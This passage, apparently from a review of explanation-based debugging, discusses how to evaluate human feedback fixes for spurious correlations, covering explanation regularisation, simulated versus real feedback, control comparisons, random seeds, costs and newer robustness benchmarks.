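The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. K is high if discouraging use of the artifact makes the worst group's labels much easier to predict. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in many of the experiments on counterfactual revisions. MultiNLI met the first two requirements and failed the third, and the image benchmark ImageNetBG failed all three. Bell and colleagues recommend measuring K on one's own data and trusting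 the benchmark with the closest value. This is more sensible than averaging all of the benchmarks, though it requires labels for the artifact.

### Explanations that agree with people

After a fix, it seems natural to check whether people who objected to the model's old explanation would accept the new one. Researchers often do this by comparing the words the explanation scores highly with the words people marked as reasons. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether better agreement means that the model really uses the words people marked.

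They trained classifiers on sentences from film reviews, adding a penalty whenever an explanation differed from the words people had marked. The explanation came from attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. They then checked agreement with other explanation methods not used in training. Agreement in the table is 100 times the probability that a method scores a marked word above an unmarked one. The last two columns give F1 scores. All results are averages, and the F1 scores are averaged over 15 random seeds, the starting numbers that control randomness in training.

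| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention across layers | ALTI | DecompX | F1, held-out | F1, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit, attention across layers | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

With the ordinary penalty, agreement more than doubled for the explanation method used in training but barely changed for most of the others. Training had satisfied the penalty by adjusting the model's last layer, while the earlier layers worked much as they had before. The model still did better on other film reviews, but probably not because it relied more on the marked words.

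The strict limit brought the explanations closer to the human marks by every method, but F1 scores fell on the held-out sentences and on all four outside review sets. Human marks may leave out words that a classifier needs, so forcing it to use only the marked words can make it perform worse.

These experiments changed the training loss, not the data. Changing the data doesn't directly reward a model for explanations that people agree with, so the same distortion is less likely. Checking a fix with an explanation method that wasn't used to collect the feedback is still safer. For example, someone who used LIME to choose the words to copy could check the fix with gradients. Even then, comparing explanations with people's judgements is better for finding remaining faults than for proving that the fix worked.

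### Simulated and real feedback

The result of an experiment also depends on who gave the feedback. Of the eleven studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey that changed the training data, five used participants selected by the researchers, two used crowd workers and four used simulated feedback. Three of the four simulations tested relabelling by planting wrong labels and having a program supply the original ones. No study in the survey that planted wrong labels asked a person to correct them.

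A simulated reviewer usually knows the right answer, gives it in full and never gets tired. Simulation is useful for comparing methods because they all receive the same feedback at almost no cost. But the results are closer to what a method could achieve with ideal feedback than to what it will achieve with real people. Hartmann and Sonntag cite the argument that a person who gives the right label may still give a wrong reason, because explaining requires deeper knowledge than labelling.

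Friedrich and colleagues relaxed the assumption by giving the program incomplete or arbitrary marks. As an earlier section described, this made altered copies much less effective on clothing pictures. The same happened on handwritten digits, where the gain from altered copies fell from 20.0 points with the whole patch marked to 6.7 with part of it marked. The gain from the penalty on input gradients barely changed, from 19.9 to 19.6 points.

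Imperfect feedback sometimes works better than perfect feedback. A method that rewards the network for using the right region gained 21 points on clothing pictures when the marks were incomplete, but lost 0.1 points when they were complete. A study that tests only perfect feedback could therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

Testing a fix on feedback with artificial noise is better than testing it on feedback with no mistakes, but real mistakes follow patterns. People comment on whatever surprises them most, and several people may share a misconception. Artificial noise made of arbitrary marks doesn't reproduce these patterns, because the marks are unrelated to the content of the image. Teso and colleagues point out that noise can do damage in more ways in explanations than in labels, because explanations carry more information. They suggest giving annotators guidance and developing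 training methods that tolerate noise.

Enouen and Galhotra compared people with a language model as reviewers. Six users crossed out concepts in one experiment, and in another a language model judged each concept from its name. The accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| | Average, people | Worst group, people | Average, language model | Worst group, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5% | 25.8% | 63.5% | 25.8% |
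| Concepts removed, no retraining | 61.2% | 13.9% | 64.6% | 2.5% |
| Concepts removed, retrained on unchanged data | 66.9% | 33.2% | 69.0% | 38.0% |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% | 76.0% | 58.3% |

The language model did about as well as the people, at least for concepts such as "beach" in a task about birds. The difference between their worst-group results is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 16 points across the six users' sessions and 6 points across the language model's three runs. Specialist tasks may be harder to automate. On skin lesions, the language model's feedback raised the area under the curve from 39.3 to 58.0, where guessing would score 50.

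The two middle rows are valuable controls. Retraining on the unchanged data accounts for some of the improvement, and without that comparison, readers would overestimate how much CBDebug's changes to the data helped. This retraining also brought in new background concepts, such as "bamboo" and "water", in place of the ones people had removed.

### Comparisons that isolate the feedback

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether an improvement came from the feedback or from extra work, extra data or luck. Most of the studies in the survey compared only a model before and after repair, or different versions of one method.

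A test needs to compare feedback on explanations with the labels that people could have given in the same time, as the study of hockey and baseball messages did. Yao and colleagues instead measured how long people needed to reach the same improvement with each kind of feedback.

Adding copies or revisions makes the dataset larger, so the result should be compared with that from an equally large dataset made without feedback. For sentence pairs, ordinary examples worked as well as counterfactual revisions. For altered copies, a suitable control is to change randomly chosen parts. The arbitrary marks used by Friedrich's team amount to this. On handwritten digits, the copies gained 20 points with correct marks but only 0.3 with arbitrary ones, so the gain did come from the correct marks. The penalty on contextual decomposition, by contrast, gained 18.2 points with correct marks and 17.8 with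 arbitrary ones.

Training with several random seeds helps separate the effect of a fix from the luck of a single run. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on a set of film reviews rose from 82.0% to as much as 94.5% after simulated feedback. Ferreira and colleagues trained a similar model on the same dataset and tested it on the same reviews. Over 15 seeds, ordinary training scored 91.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and the best average with feedback was 93.1. The two studies use different scores (accuracy and F1) and may differ in training details. Still, 82.0 is about two standard deviations below the later average. If the baseline is an unlucky run, a two-point improvement can look like a twelve-point one. Ferreira's group found that much of the average gain came from having fewer poor runs, which can't be seen from a single run.

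Neither the people who give feedback nor the developers who choose the settings should see the final test. The crowd workers who cleaned the newsgroup posts, for example, did not see it. Developers should also put as much effort into tuning the uncorrected model as the corrected one. Bell's team cite two studies in which ordinary training, with enough tuning, was surprisingly robust.

### What a fix costs

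The full cost of a round of feedback has three parts:

cost = explanations × cost of each + hours of feedback × hourly wage + training runs × cost of each

The studies in the survey measured only part of the work involved in a fix. Those on influential examples usually counted the explanations, and those with people usually timed the feedback. Leaving out the rest matters little for a small classifier but could reverse the conclusion for a large one. In the newsgroup experiment, a series of three classifiers took about 11 minutes of human marking and 30 LIME explanations. If LIME runs the model on 5,000 altered copies for each explanation, that makes 150,000 predictions. These take very little computing with a support vector machine, but at one second each they would take almost 42 hours, before any retraining.

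Good tools can reduce the time people spend giving feedback. Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to correct a model's explanation in XMD and about 110 seconds to mark the important words from scratch. In a simulation based on these times, XMD's advantage was largest when annotators had less than an hour. Two annotators are too few for a firm estimate, and the comparison doesn't include plain labelling.

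Outlining the relevant pixels in an image takes more effort than crossing out a word, so Teso and colleagues recommend asking for corrections only where labels aren't enough.

### Artifacts that a script could remove

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues that the usual tests are too easy or unrealistic. Many of the artifacts are so obvious that simple preprocessing could remove them, for instance by deleting punctuation and blanking out names. A program can strip the headers from newsgroup posts without explanations or crowd workers. Researchers could address this criticism by running the preprocessing first and reporting how much human feedback improves on it.

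Rarer faults are harder to find because a summary of the whole model may not show them, and people may have to read many individual explanations before finding one. The survey also cites Smith-Renner and colleagues' finding that feedback brings only minor improvements when a model is already reasonably good. Large gains on a badly broken classifier are therefore a poor guide to how much feedback would improve a product that mostly works.

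Some recent benchmarks test for faults that nobody planted. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from questions about images that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered wrongly. A vision-language model flags the errors that a spurious correlation probably caused, and people check the flagged cases. A model then describes two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. But selecting cases from one model's errors introduces the bias that Gardner's team wanted to avoid, so the benchmark may miss faults that other models have.

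*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) also plants artifacts, which keeps the experiment controlled, but it varies how common they are. Its tasks cover mathematics, questions about documents and instructions with constraints. It adds spurious features, such as a date unrelated to whether an answer is correct, to either 10% or 90% of the data used for further training of language models. The 10% setting is closer to the rare faults raised as a concern in the survey, and a repair method that works only at 90% would be of limited use.
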